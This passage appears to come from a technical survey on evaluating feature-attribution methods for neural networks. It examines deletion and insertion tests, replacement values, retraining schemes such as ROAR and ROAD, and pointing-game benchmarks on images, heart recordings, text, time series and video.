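An alpha of 1 means that the methods rank the same on every image, and 0 means that agreement is no better than chance. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The comparison covered SHAP, gradient times input, two methods without negative scores and the edge detector, all on one small network. The highest alpha was 0.48, for replacing the top 100 pixels with the average colour. Excluding the edge detector, whose consistently low rank had inflated the agreement, lowered it to 0.37. Using random colours instead of the average lowered it further, to 0.13.

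The average ranking isn't just noise, because with 10,000 images the confidence intervals around the averages were very narrow. A researcher choosing a method for a whole dataset can rely on the average under the stated protocol, but a doctor looking at one heatmap learns little from knowing that its method usually ranks higher. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) uses the same check and says that a metric should ideally rank the methods identically on every image. That standard seems too strict, since one method may really be better on some images and another on others. A low alpha could result from either this variation or a noisy test.

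Tomsett and colleagues also compared the average fall in output when the highest-scored pixels are removed first with the average fall when the lowest-scored pixels are removed first. Across images, the two scores were positively correlated for every method, with a correlation of +0.77 for SHAP. One might expect a negative correlation, because a good map should produce a large fall in the first case and a small fall in the second. The most likely explanation is that some predictions collapse whichever pixels the evaluator removes, so much of the variation in the score reflects the image rather than the map. Subtracting the score for a random removal order on the same image should remove part of this effect.

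The average rankings from the two tests were roughly opposite. Gradient times input ranked first when pixels were replaced with the average colour from the highest score down, and last when they were replaced from the lowest score up. Tomsett and colleagues present their study of one network and one dataset as an illustration that scores from such tests can be unreliable, not as a general estimate. Later work supports the concern about protocol. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that deletion and insertion rankings depend heavily on the replacement value, and the order of the networks in the wafer study changed when Jia and colleagues blurred pixels instead of zeroing them.

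### A checklist

Sarpong and Commey propose a reporting checklist for attributions, and suppression tests need one too. A fair comparison has:

1. The same trained network and the same inputs for every method.
2. Budgets that match as shares of the input, and removed units of the same size.
3. One target class per input, fixed along the whole curve.
4. One rule for negative scores and one for ties, including maps without any ranking.
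5. The same replacement value for every method, and a second one as a check.
6. A named outcome: accuracy, class probability or logit.
7. Full curves for both the removal test and the keep-only test.
8. Random order, input magnitude and single-part occlusion as controls.
9. A note of any method trained or tuned on the test's own quantity, with its results on a measure it did not optimise.
10. Paired differences between methods, with separate uncertainty for inputs, training runs and other random steps.

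## What should replace the suppressed values, and should the model be retrained?

When an evaluator replaces part of an input, the output may fall because the model has lost information it relied on. But the output may also fall because the altered input is out of distribution (unlike anything in the model's training data), even if the model didn't rely on the removed information.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the second effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, which cut a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels still held most of the information needed to name the object, but the original network couldn't use it.

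In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) accept that, for any single trained model, the change to the input caused the fall in output. A model for which the altered input was in distribution would be a different model. But they worry that outputs on such inputs depend on things nobody expects an attribution to reflect, such as the model's random initial weights. Suppose a language model learns to judge the sentiment of single words, and an evaluator then replaces each word with a special mask token. That token never appeared in the sentiment data, so the model's output for it reflects its initial weights and training settings more than anything it learned about sentiment. The test can still support a claim about how this edit affects this model, but not about which evidence the model has learned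 to use.

### How the replacement value changes the ranking

*Back to the Baseline* tested more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50, using 11 ways of replacing pixels. These included constants (such as zero or the average colour), random noise, shuffled pixels, and scrambling the image's frequency components. The ranking of methods by deletion area changed greatly from one replacement scheme to another, while the ranking by insertion area looked stable.

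That stability may be misleading. At each step of the curves, the researchers measured the distance between the network's internal representations of the altered image and the nearest training image. About 80% of the insertion score came from images that were far out of distribution, while about 80% of the deletion score came from images that were not. Because insertion starts from a blank or blurred image, it may favour maps that make the image resemble the training images within a few steps, whatever the replacement. Insertion rankings were less stable on a vision transformer than on the ResNet50.

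Part of the contrast comes from the shapes of the curves. A good deletion curve falls early, so most of its area lies in the first steps, when the image is nearly intact. The 80% figures also show where the area accumulates but not where the methods differ, and only those differences affect a ranking.

The replacement can matter even in a model with only two inputs. In this example, the score is 3a + b, with a = 1 and b = 5, so it equals 8. The table gives the average change in the score when an evaluator edits one input.

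| Edit | Change from editing a | Change from editing b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Set the input to 0 | −3 | −5 |
| Add noise with a mean of 0.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| Replace the input with noise with a mean of 0.5 | −1.5 | −4.5 |
| Set the input to −2 | −9 | −7 |

Zeroing changes the score more for b, but adding noise changes it more for a. Two propositions in *Back to the Baseline* generalise this to all linear models. When inputs are replaced with zero, methods that rank them by weight times value get the best deletion scores. These methods include gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE. When noise drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1 is added instead, the best scores supposedly go to methods that rank inputs by weight alone, namely the plain gradient and SmoothGrad (the average gradient over noisy copies of the input).

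The second proposition has a sign error. The paper defines a lower deletion score as better, but noise with a positive mean raises the output when the weights are positive, so the best order edits the input with the smallest weight first. In the example, editing b first gives scores of 8.5 and then 10, while editing a first gives 9.5 and then 10. The plain gradient ranks a first, so it gets the worse result. The proposition would hold if the evaluator scored the size of the change, or if the noise had a negative mean. Also, the noise schemes in the paper's experiments replace pixels instead of adding to them, and the third row of the table shows no reversal with replacement.

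The choice of replacement value can still reverse a ranking, even for a linear model. If r is the replacement value, replacing an input lowers the score by its weight times (value − r), which is 3(1 − r) for a and 5 − r for b. Input b matters more when r is 0, but a matters more whenever r is below −1, as in the last row. Such values are realistic for images, because many networks receive pixel values shifted and rescaled so that the average colour is 0 and black is about −2. Switching from grey to black patches can therefore change which input ranks higher.

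### Removing information without creating a strange image

A good replacement should remove information while keeping the image in distribution. *Back to the Baseline* measures removal by the fall in the overall size of the class scores, and distribution shift by the distance to the nearest training image. None of the existing schemes did well on both, and those that removed more information pushed the images further out of distribution. With most schemes, the network also confidently predicted a class for an image made only of replacement values, so those values were not neutral.

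Using a generative model to fill in something plausible makes the removal test unreliable for a classifier like the one that identified wolves by the snow behind them. The generative model replaces the snow with new snow because snow fits the surroundings, so the classifier's output stays high and a map that correctly marks the snow fails the test. A map that marks the animal also fails, since painting snow over the animal adds evidence for "wolf". The paper concludes that the replacement should depend on the network but not on the image.

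Its own proposal is an image optimised for each network. The optimisation keeps coarse and fine patterns at their average strength in the training images, so that the result looks fairly natural, and rearranges them until the activations in the network's second-to-last layer are close to zero. The class scores then depend only on the last layer's constant terms. The resulting images differ greatly between networks, so an image that works as a blank for one network may not work for others.

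This replacement had a better trade-off than the existing schemes, but the evidence for it is limited. The optimisation targets nearly the same quantity as the measure of removal, so a good score on that measure is unsurprising. The researchers also didn't test whether the new replacement recovers a ranking known to be correct. And an image that is neutral as a whole may not be neutral when only a patch of it is pasted into another image.

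Evaluators still mostly use simple replacements. In 2026, Møller and colleagues used zeros for deletion tests and blur for insertion tests, choices they treat as standard. Evaluators could also abuse the freedom to choose. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* shows that seemingly harmless changes to an evaluation's settings can greatly change its outcome, across several datasets, models and explanation methods. It recommends ranking methods across many settings instead of one.

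### Retraining on the suppressed data

If a network fails because it has never encountered grey patches, one can train a network that has. Hooker and colleagues call their version ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Train a network and compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scored pixels, for example the top 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
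4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Lower accuracy counts in favour of the attribution.
5. Repeat the training five times, and repeat everything for other budgets.

On three large image datasets, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals) all did worse after retraining than a random ranking of the pixels, at every removal level from 10% to 90%. The same methods had appeared to work without retraining. SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squared gradients over noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the gradients over such copies, did far better than random. A version of ROAR that keeps the top-ranked pixels and removes the rest found little difference between the methods.

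But the new network can use anything left in the images, whether or not the original network used it. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) gives a counterexample, which we can restate with two coin flips. The label is the first flip, and the second is irrelevant. If a badly trained network relies on the second flip, a faithful attribution marks it. ROAR then removes the second flip, but the new network still predicts the label from the first with 100% accuracy, which is the worst possible result for the attribution. An attribution that always marks the first flip gets the best possible result for every network, though it contains no information about any of them.

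Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is a different model. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model, and if it doesn't, the inputs were either useless to that model or redundant. The coin example shows that the first inference can fail when the original model ignored a useful input. It fails less often for well-trained models, which usually use most of the useful inputs.

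Their validation experiment also shows how the two questions differ. They generated data with 16 features. Only four contained a signal about the label, but all 16 contained a shared nuisance, usually much stronger than the signal. They then removed the other 12 features first, which they considered the worst possible ranking. The accuracy of a linear model fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it didn't fall until those 12 were gone.

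They concluded that the test without retraining had wrongly rewarded a bad ranking. But a linear model fitted to such data uses the twelve features to subtract the nuisance from the other four, just as a model can use age to correct a blood pressure reading. The original model therefore depended on the twelve features, and the test without retraining detected this. ROAR correctly showed that the remaining four contained enough information for a new model.

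ROAR also favours maps with large, solid regions. Song and colleagues ran it on photographs of 200 bird species with two control rankings that don't use the model. One removed random pixels and the other removed a random rectangle of the same total area.

| Share removed | Accuracy after removing random pixels | Accuracy after removing a random rectangle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
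| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

A new network can largely reconstruct scattered pixels from their neighbours, but not a missing rectangle. Blurring attribution maps, which makes the removed regions more solid, improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. A blur uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the model. The blurring result is weaker evidence than the rectangles, because a blur can also bring out useful information in a noisy map, although neither control contained any such information. The bias towards solid regions may partly explain the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which Hooker and colleagues noticed tended to remove whole objects.

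### When the mask gives away the class

Retraining also lets the new network learn to predict the class from which values were suppressed. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* illustrates this with a classifier that must decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution marks the object, so the evaluator blanks the left side in one class and the right side in the other. The new network can then classify each image by the position of the blank region. Its accuracy stays high, so ROAR gives the good attribution a bad score.

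The paper divides the information about the class in an altered image into three terms:

information in the altered image = information in the remaining pixel values, given the mask + information in the mask − mask information that the altered image doesn't reveal

In the left-or-right example, the remaining pixels contain 0 bits about the class and the mask contains 1 bit, which is enough to determine the class. A constant colour makes the mask visible, so the total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If the replacement hid the mask perfectly, the total would be 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 bits, the correct value.

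The leak can be large on ordinary data. The masks show which pixels an attribution selected, but not their colours. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a network trained only on these masks reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. Random masks contain no information about the class, so leakage may also explain how established methods could do worse than a random order in ROAR.

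To hide the mask, the paper estimates each missing pixel from its eight neighbours:

pixel = 1/6 × (sum of the four direct neighbours) + 1/12 × (sum of the four diagonal neighbours)

When a missing pixel's neighbours are missing too, the equations for their values have to be solved together. Adding a little noise then makes the smooth replacement harder to detect. A network trained to spot replaced pixels made almost no mistakes when they were filled with a constant colour, but many more with this method.

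The resulting test is called ROAD, for "remove and debias". The paper used it to rank eight attribution methods, and compared rankings using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Without retraining, the correlation between the rankings from removing the highest-scored pixels first and removing the lowest-scored first was 0.58 with ROAD, compared with 0.01 with a constant colour. ROAD's rankings with and without retraining were also similar, with a correlation of 0.84 for one removal order and 0.94 for the other, compared with 0.15 and 0.09 for a constant colour. ROAD therefore skips retraining, which cut the time for evaluating one method from 3,903 seconds to 33.

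Tests can agree without being accurate. The two removal orders can legitimately disagree when the evidence is redundant, and the paper says that perfect agreement might not be desirable. Song and colleagues found that blurring the maps improved ROAD results in 78 of 81 comparisons, so hiding the mask did not remove the preference for solid regions. Filling from the neighbours also has a milder version of the snow problem, since a pixel that is easy to predict from its neighbours hardly changes when replaced.

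Leakage is most serious when retraining lets the network learn to predict the class from the masks. Without retraining, the network has no chance to learn this, but it may still classify a dog-shaped hole as a dog.

### Training a model to expect gaps

Another approach is to train the model on blanked inputs before the evaluation. For text classifiers, Hase and colleagues add a copy of every training text that has the same label but keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. The choice of words doesn't depend on any attribution, so the masks can't leak the class. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy on normal text by an average of 0.7 percentage points but made the models much more robust to missing words.

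The evaluator then tests the same model that makes the predictions, which is an advantage over ROAR. But this helps only people willing to use the new model, not someone who has to audit an existing one. The training may also change what the model relies on. For example, a film review classifier that is often trained on only a twentieth of a review's words may learn to use many separate clues.

Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, train the classifier together with a second network that chooses which regions to keep. They replace the other regions with noise that has the same mean and spread as the image, and train the classifier on both masked and unmasked images. They present the kept regions as sufficient for the prediction. However, the second network receives the whole image, so the shape of its mask could in principle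 encode the class. Random masks avoid this problem, so they are safer for evaluation.

For an existing model, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, fine-tune a copy on inputs with random parts missing, and use this one copy to test every attribution method. They also limit how much the test removes. If the input has n parts, training removes at most a share β of them, and the evaluator wants to remove a share α of the s highest-scored parts, then

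number of parts removed = the smaller of α × s and β × n

Suppose an input has 1,000 parts, β is 10%, s is 400 and α is 50%. The evaluator would remove 200 of the top 400 parts, but the limit reduces this to 100, chosen at random from those 400. The copy therefore never receives an input with more parts missing than it did in training.

Zheng and colleagues checked the removal tests by replacing growing shares of an attribution with noise, so they knew the correct order of the resulting versions. The table shows the correlation between that order and the one each test produced, where 1 is a perfect match and −1 is exactly backwards. Their paper reports these correlations with the opposite sign.

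| Dataset and attribution | Plain removal | ROAR | Random partial removal, original model | F-Fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On CIFAR-100 with Grad-CAM, plain removal and ROAR both rated noisier maps as better. F-Fidelity did best, but in three of the four rows, removing a random part of the top-scored pixels was enough without fine-tuning. The keep-only versions of all four tests recovered the order perfectly on these images. On boiler sensor data, the keep-only test was the one that improved, from 0.22 with plain removal to 0.86 with F-Fidelity. On short film reviews, plain removal already recovered the order perfectly, so the other tests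 could not improve on it.

This check assumes that the original attribution was good, because adding noise to a worthless map doesn't make it worse. Distinguishing a map from a noisier copy of itself is also easier than choosing between two reasonable methods. Finally, the fine-tuned copy is a different model from the original, an objection Hase and colleagues had already raised to an earlier test that used a separate model for evaluation.

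### Combining both removal orders

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, leave the model alone and change the score instead. They start from a set of contradictory rankings, listed here from best to worst:

| Replacement | Highest-scored parts removed first | Lowest-scored parts removed first |
| --- | --- | --- |
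| Pixels from a random training image | Integrated gradients, relevance propagation, gradient | Relevance propagation, gradient, integrated gradients |
| Content painted in by a generative model | Relevance propagation, gradient, integrated gradients | Integrated gradients, relevance propagation, gradient |

Changing the replacement has the same effect here as reversing the removal order. The explanation relies on R, a measure of how robust a network is to a replacement. R is the average probability of the original class as regions are removed in random order. It varied most with the type of replacement, and less with the number and shape of the regions or the network. The network still mattered, because patches of average colour affected the predictions of two differently trained ResNet50s very differently, and one stayed confident even when most of the image was missing.

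When R is low, almost any removal destroys the prediction, so there is little room for a good map to make the output fall faster. There is more room for it to keep the output high when the lowest-scored parts go first. When R is high, the opposite is true. Blücher and colleagues therefore use what is essentially the degradation score, which adds up a map's lead over a random order in both tests:

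combined score = (area, lowest first − R) + (R − area, highest first)

R cancels out, so the combined score is the gap between the two areas. Suppose a harsh replacement has an R of 0.2 and gives areas of 0.5 and 0.1, while a gentle one has an R of 0.6 and gives areas of 0.7 and 0.3. The combined score is 0.4 in both cases. In their experiments, the combined score ranked attribution methods consistently across 40 combinations of replacements, regions and networks.

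By contrast, *Back to the Baseline* reports that with 12 attribution methods and 10 replacement schemes, rankings by the combined score still depended on the scheme. The paper attributes the difference to a lack of schemes that remove a lot of information in the earlier experiments. The combined score can't solve the problem in general, because subtracting the areas cancels an effect that is the same for every map but not one that depends on which inputs the map ranks first. In the two-input model with a replacement of 0, ranking b first gives 3 after one removal in one order and 5 in the other, so the gap is 2, while ranking a first gives a gap of −2. If the replacement is −2, the gaps are reversed.

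### Which question each test answers

The remedies change different parts of the test, so they also change what a good result means.

| Test | Question it answers |
| --- | --- |
| Original model, constant replacement | How does the output change when these parts take this value? |
| Original model, replacement predicted from the surroundings (ROAD or a generative model) | What do these parts add to what the rest of the input implies? |
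| ROAR | How well can a new model predict the label from what is left, including the shape of the gaps? |
| Model trained on randomly masked inputs | Which parts does this gap-tolerant model need or find sufficient? |
| F-Fidelity | Which parts matter to a fine-tuned copy of the model? |
| Combined score | How far apart are the two removal orders, for a given model and replacement? |

Someone looking for the parts of a scan that contain information about a disease may want ROAR, with a replacement that hides which pixels were removed. Someone auditing a deployed classifier needs a test that leaves it unchanged, because a retrained network may no longer use the shortcut the audit is meant to find. The auditor should choose several replacements before looking at the results and report the ranking for each. If black and average colour give different rankings, averaging those rankings would hide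 a real difference, since each may be correct for its own replacement.

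## Can the pointing game be played on text and time series?

In *TSInsight*, a study of attributions for time series, Siddiqui, Mercier and colleagues (2020) called the pointing game "not directly applicable" to such data and used a suppression test instead. The pointing game would have an advantage for text and time series because it leaves the input intact, so nobody has to choose a replacement for a removed part. Deleting a word can break a sentence, and zeroing a stretch of signal can create a new pattern.

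The most obvious obstacle is the lack of ground truth for where an attribution should point. Anyone can draw a box around a dog in a photo, but a factory sensor recording contains no objects, and even an engineer may not know which part shows a fault.

The information that separates the classes may also be spread over many time steps. *TimeSliver* (2026), which introduces an explainable classifier for time series, notes that this is often the case. If the information covers the whole series, every point counts as a hit, and good and bad maps score the same.

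Some patterns don't belong to any single time step. Suppose a classifier separates slow vibrations from fast ones, and both swing between −1 and 1. A reading of 0.5 fits either class equally well, because the classes differ only in the spacing of their peaks. It would make more sense to mark a band of frequencies than a moment. The pointing game could then be played with methods that score frequencies, several of which are reviewed in *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026).

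But a result for frequencies doesn't carry over to time. As *On the Necessity of Multi-Domain Explanation* (2025) points out, a method may highlight one feature in time and a different one in frequency. A signal can't be both very brief and confined to a narrow band of frequencies, so if the scores are sharply concentrated in both time and frequency, they must describe different features. If a classifier used both a short spike and a steady hum, for example, we couldn't learn anything about the hum from a hit on the spike.

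### Heartbeats as marked objects

Some time series contain something like objects, such as the beats in a heart recording. Suh, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram*, used recordings in which every beat has a label. Each input lasted about 8 seconds and had 2,049 readings. A network had to decide whether all the beats were normal or at least one was premature and, if so, which of two types it was. An attribution method scored a hit if the reading it scored highest fell on a premature beat.

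Suh and colleagues kept only the recordings that the network classified correctly with over 90% confidence, so that a low score would reflect the attribution method and not a poor classifier. They also measured how much the readings with the highest attributions overlapped with the premature beats. If the beats contained n readings, they took the n readings with the highest attributions and divided the number of readings in both sets by the number in at least one.

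| Method | Pointing game | Overlap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random scores | 18.6% | 10.9% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 22.5% | 13.8% |
| Gradient | 36.5% | 19.0% |
| KernelSHAP | 39.8% | 11.6% |
| Gradient times input | 57.4% | 21.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.4% | 22.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 70.5% | 48.5% |

Integrated gradients nearly matched Grad-CAM in the pointing game, but its maps overlapped the target less than half as much. As with photographs, a hit doesn't require the map to cover the target.

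High confidence doesn't show that the network used the marked beat. A premature beat comes too early, so part of the evidence for it is the short gap before it. Suh and colleagues divided the recording halfway between neighbouring peaks, which assigns the first half of that gap to the preceding normal beat. A faithful attribution map could have its highest value there and be counted as a miss.

Later results on heart recordings are hard to interpret for the same reason. *IECG* (2026) measures, roughly, how often a reading inside a marked abnormality has a higher heatmap score than one outside it, so 50% is chance. Three large pretrained models scored between 50% and 61%, while the paper's own model reached 75.6%. The low scores could mean that those models relied on something outside the marked stretches, or that their heatmaps did not show what they relied on.

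### Texts with a built-in answer key

In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) argued that the words people mark as relevant are the wrong target for a pointing game on text. In their collection of posts from 20 online newsgroups, the surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times, 11 of them in posts about electronics, so a classifier trained on the posts would probably learn to associate the name with that topic. In one post, relevance propagation marked "Kolstad" as evidence for electronics, but the human annotator had not marked it. If the classifier did use the name, scoring against the human marks would penalise the method for correctly identifying it.

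Poerner and colleagues therefore designed two tests that need no human marks and don't blank any words. The first uses hybrid documents:

1. Split the test documents into sentences and shuffle them.
2. Join ten sentences at a time into a new document.
3. Let the classifier predict a class for it.
4. Count a hit if the highest-scored word comes from a sentence whose original document had that class.

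Researchers later applied the same idea to images, using grids of photographs. "Kolstad" would now correctly count as a hit for electronics. Poerner and colleagues discarded a document if the predicted class matched none of its ten sentences. This removed 14% to 20% of the newsgroup documents but almost none of those made from Yelp reviews, which the classifier labeled positive or negative.

In the second test, a network reads a Wikipedia sentence up to the verb and predicts whether the verb will be singular or plural. In "the children with the telescope are home", the plural "are" agrees with "children", not with the nearer noun "telescope". When the prediction is correct, an attribution method gets a hit if it scores the subject higher than any other word.

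The table gives results for GRUs, a type of network that reads text word by word. The third column uses lists of relevant words that a person made for newsgroup posts. LIMSSE, which Poerner and colleagues introduced, is a version of LIME that runs the classifier on random snippets of one to six words.

| Method | Yelp hybrids | Newsgroup hybrids | Human-marked words | Subject of the verb |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
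| Random word | 69% | 20% | 9% | 27% |
| Last word before the verb | – | – | – | 66% |
| Size of the gradient | 61% | 45% | 26% | 48% |
| Gradient times input | 88% | 79% | 80% | 81% |
| Occlusion of one word | 80% | 78% | 77% | 91% |
| Relevance propagation | 92% | 82% | 85% | 90% |
| LIMSSE | 94% | 85% | 85% | 62% |

Compared with chance, the size of the gradient worked better on newsgroups than on Yelp. It scored 45% on newsgroups, more than twice the random control, and 61% on Yelp, which was below the control. Without the control, the raw scores would suggest the reverse. Poerner and colleagues suspect that gradient size does badly because it ignores sign, so it can't separate evidence for a class from evidence against it.

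Random pointing scores so well on Yelp because there are only two classes. If half of all sentences came from positive reviews and the classifier always chose the majority class, a random sentence would match the prediction 62% of the time, and an uneven mix of reviews would raise that figure. With 20 newsgroups, only about two of the ten sentences tend to match. To compare scores across the two collections, we can rescale them so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1:

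rescaled score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

Relevance propagation scores (0.92 − 0.69) / 0.31 = 0.74 on Yelp and (0.82 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.78 on newsgroups, so it does about equally well on both.

In the grammar test, always choosing the last word scored 66%, because English subjects often come right before their verbs. Gradient size scored lower, and so did LIMSSE, the method that did best on hybrid documents. LIMSSE can't detect a dependency longer than its snippets. In one example, it highlighted every singular noun, whether or not it was the subject. A method's success on one kind of text task is therefore weak evidence that it will succeed on another.

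Poerner and colleagues acknowledge exceptions to both answer keys. A positive review may contain neutral or negative sentences, and the subject is not always the only clue to the verb's number. In "few if any events in history are", for example, "few" already suggests a plural. They conclude that readers should distrust the absolute scores but can still compare methods. That seems right for large gaps, such as 90% against 62%, but is less clear for small ones, because a method that faithfully points at "few" loses a point.

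They also tested wrong predictions. The target is better here because it depends on what the network predicted, whereas a box around an object in an image stays the same even when the network makes a mistake. Suppose a network is given "the key to the cabinets" and wrongly predicts a plural verb. The target is then "cabinets", a noun with the predicted number, instead of the real subject, "key". Relevance propagation hit such a noun in 52% to 63% of errors, depending on the network, compared with about 12% for random pointing.

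### Does a low score convict the method or the model?

Poerner and colleagues assumed that the networks used the subject, so they counted a miss as an error in the attribution method. In *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs*, Hao (2020) instead trusted relevance propagation and used the same score to judge the model. The model was an LSTM, another network that reads word by word, trained to predict the next word of Wikipedia text.

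The test sentences followed fixed templates. Hao took the difference between the model's scores for the singular and plural forms of the verb, attributed it to the words before the verb, and added up the attributions within each part of the sentence, so "in front of" counts as one part. The method scored a hit if the subject noun had the largest total, positive or negative. The random column below is a control that the study doesn't report, equal to one divided by the number of parts.

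| Sentence type | Example | Random | Correct verb form | Pointing accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple | The senators laugh | 50% | 100% | 65% |
| Reported statement | The mechanic said the manager laughs | 20% | 96% | 55% |
| Subject relative clause | The customer that hates the dancer laughs | 17% | 87% | 46% |
| Prepositional phrase | The surgeon in front of the ministers laughs | 20% | 84% | 32% |
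| Object relative clause | The officers that the parents hate laugh | 17% | 69% | 16% |
| Two verbs, short | The farmers smile and swim | 25% | 99% | 25% |

The method scores 65% on simple sentences, where chance is 50%, and 16% on object relative clauses, where chance is 17%. Part of this fall comes from the longer sentences, which lower the chance rate, but sentence length alone doesn't explain why the method no longer beats chance.

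Across all templates, pointing accuracy and the share of correct verb forms had a correlation of 0.65. Hao took this as evidence that the model gets the verb right by identifying the subject, and concluded that it can't handle object relative clauses. The model's errors support that conclusion, since it chose the correct form only 69% of the time when guessing would give 50%. It may have relied on "parents" and "hate" instead of "officers", in which case a faithful map would highlight those words and fail the pointing test.

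On sentences with two verbs, the model was right 99% of the time, but pointing accuracy was no better than chance. Hao attributes this to the model copying the number from the first verb, since "smile" must agree with the same subject as "swim". If so, the low pointing accuracy comes from an answer key that leaves out a second good clue, not from a fault in the model or the method.

In simple sentences, the only word besides the noun is "The", which is the same in singular and plural sentences. The model always chose the right verb form, so it must have used the noun, yet relevance propagation gave "The" a larger relevance score than the noun in 35% of cases. A small example suggests that this is not clear evidence against the method. Suppose the model's output is positive for a plural verb and negative for a singular one, and that "The" always adds 3, a plural noun adds 2 and a singular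 noun subtracts 4.

| Sentence | From "The" | From the noun | Total | Verb | Largest contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plural | +3 | +2 | +5 | Plural | "The" |
| Singular | +3 | −4 | −1 | Singular | Noun |

The model is always right, but an attribution that reports these contributions exactly would score only 50% in the pointing game. The game treats the word that determines the model's choice of verb as the word with the largest contribution. Here the noun determines the verb, but it doesn't always make the largest contribution.

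Changing the noun would show more directly whether the model uses the subject. If the model's preference switches when "officers" becomes "officer" and the rest of the sentence stays the same, it uses the subject, whatever the map highlights.

*Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (Hao, 2020) gives separate evidence that attribution methods can fail on LSTMs. Hao set the weights of small networks by hand so that they solved artificial language tasks perfectly using a known strategy. All five attribution methods tested produced wrong heatmaps for these networks. We therefore can't assume, as the agreement study does, that a low score reflects the model rather than the attribution method.

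### Planted windows in time series

For time series, researchers often create the answer key along with the data. Baer (2026), in *xaitimesynth*, presents a software package that adds a pattern to background noise and records where it put it:

series = background + pattern (zero outside its window)

In the package's example, each series has 100 time steps. Series in one class contain a single smooth bump, and series in the other contain a short oscillation. Either pattern falls in a randomly placed window of 30 steps. One of the package's scores is the pointing game, with this window as the target.

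If the window covers 30 steps of a 100-step series, a randomly chosen step has a 30% chance of a hit. Always pointing at the middle step does better, because a window that must fit inside the series covers the middle more often than the ends. If every starting position is equally likely, 30 of the window's 71 possible positions cover the middle, so the hit rate is 30/71, or 42%. The table also includes the two window lengths that Baer and colleagues used in their 2025 experiments.

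| Window | Series | Random step | Middle step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 steps | 100 steps | 30% | 42% |
| 30 steps | 150 steps | 20% | 25% |
| 60 steps | 150 steps | 40% | 66% |

With the longest windows, a method that tends to highlight the middle of the series could score 66% without using any information about the model or the input. Comparing raw scores between short and long windows would also be misleading. Baer and colleagues corrected their own localisation measure for window length with the same rescaling as above.

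Planting the pattern doesn't prove that the model uses it. Baer describes the usual argument that an accurate model probably relies on the pattern if nothing else distinguishes the classes. The argument fails if generating the data introduces other differences between the classes.

Standardising each series can do this. In one of the 2025 datasets, the pattern raised the series by 2 for 30 steps in one class and 60 in the other. The longer version raises the mean of the series by 2 × 60/150 = 0.8, and the shorter one by 0.4. If each series is standardised separately, subtracting the mean therefore lowers the steps outside the window to averages of −0.8 and −0.4, and dividing by the standard deviation turns these into about −0.57 and −0.31. A network could use that difference to classify the series from steps outside the window. This may help explain why attributions for the longer version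 matched the window hardly better than chance, though the study doesn't test this.

A hit also gives little information about which part of the pattern mattered. If an oscillation lasts 60 steps, pointing to any of them counts as a hit, even where the wave crosses zero. The test can show that a method finds the right stretch, but not that it identifies the pattern the model responds to.

### Pointing in video

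Researchers have played the pointing game on video in both space and time. In *Excitation Backprop for RNNs*, Bargal, Zunino and colleagues (2017) extended excitation backprop, the method introduced alongside the pointing game, to networks that process video frame by frame. They tested it on about 3,000 videos of people performing actions such as surfing, and counted a frame as a hit if the highest-scored point fell on or near the box around the person.

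The plain method scored 61.5% and the contrastive version 39.1%, although the contrastive version had clearly won on photographs. The contrastive version pointed at the waves for surfing and at the hoop for a basketball dunk. Bargal and colleagues reason that a person standing upright doesn't distinguish one action from another, so the contrastive map highlights the things that do. If so, the plain method scored higher because it marked people rather than because it was more faithful.

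They also played the game in time, using video clips of 128 frames and counting a hit when the map peaked between the annotated start and end of the action. Choosing a random frame scored 57.3%, so the actions must fill much of the clips. The contrastive method scored 65.1%. Choosing the frame where the network gave the action the highest probability scored slightly higher, at 65.8%, and is a useful control because it involves the model but no attribution.

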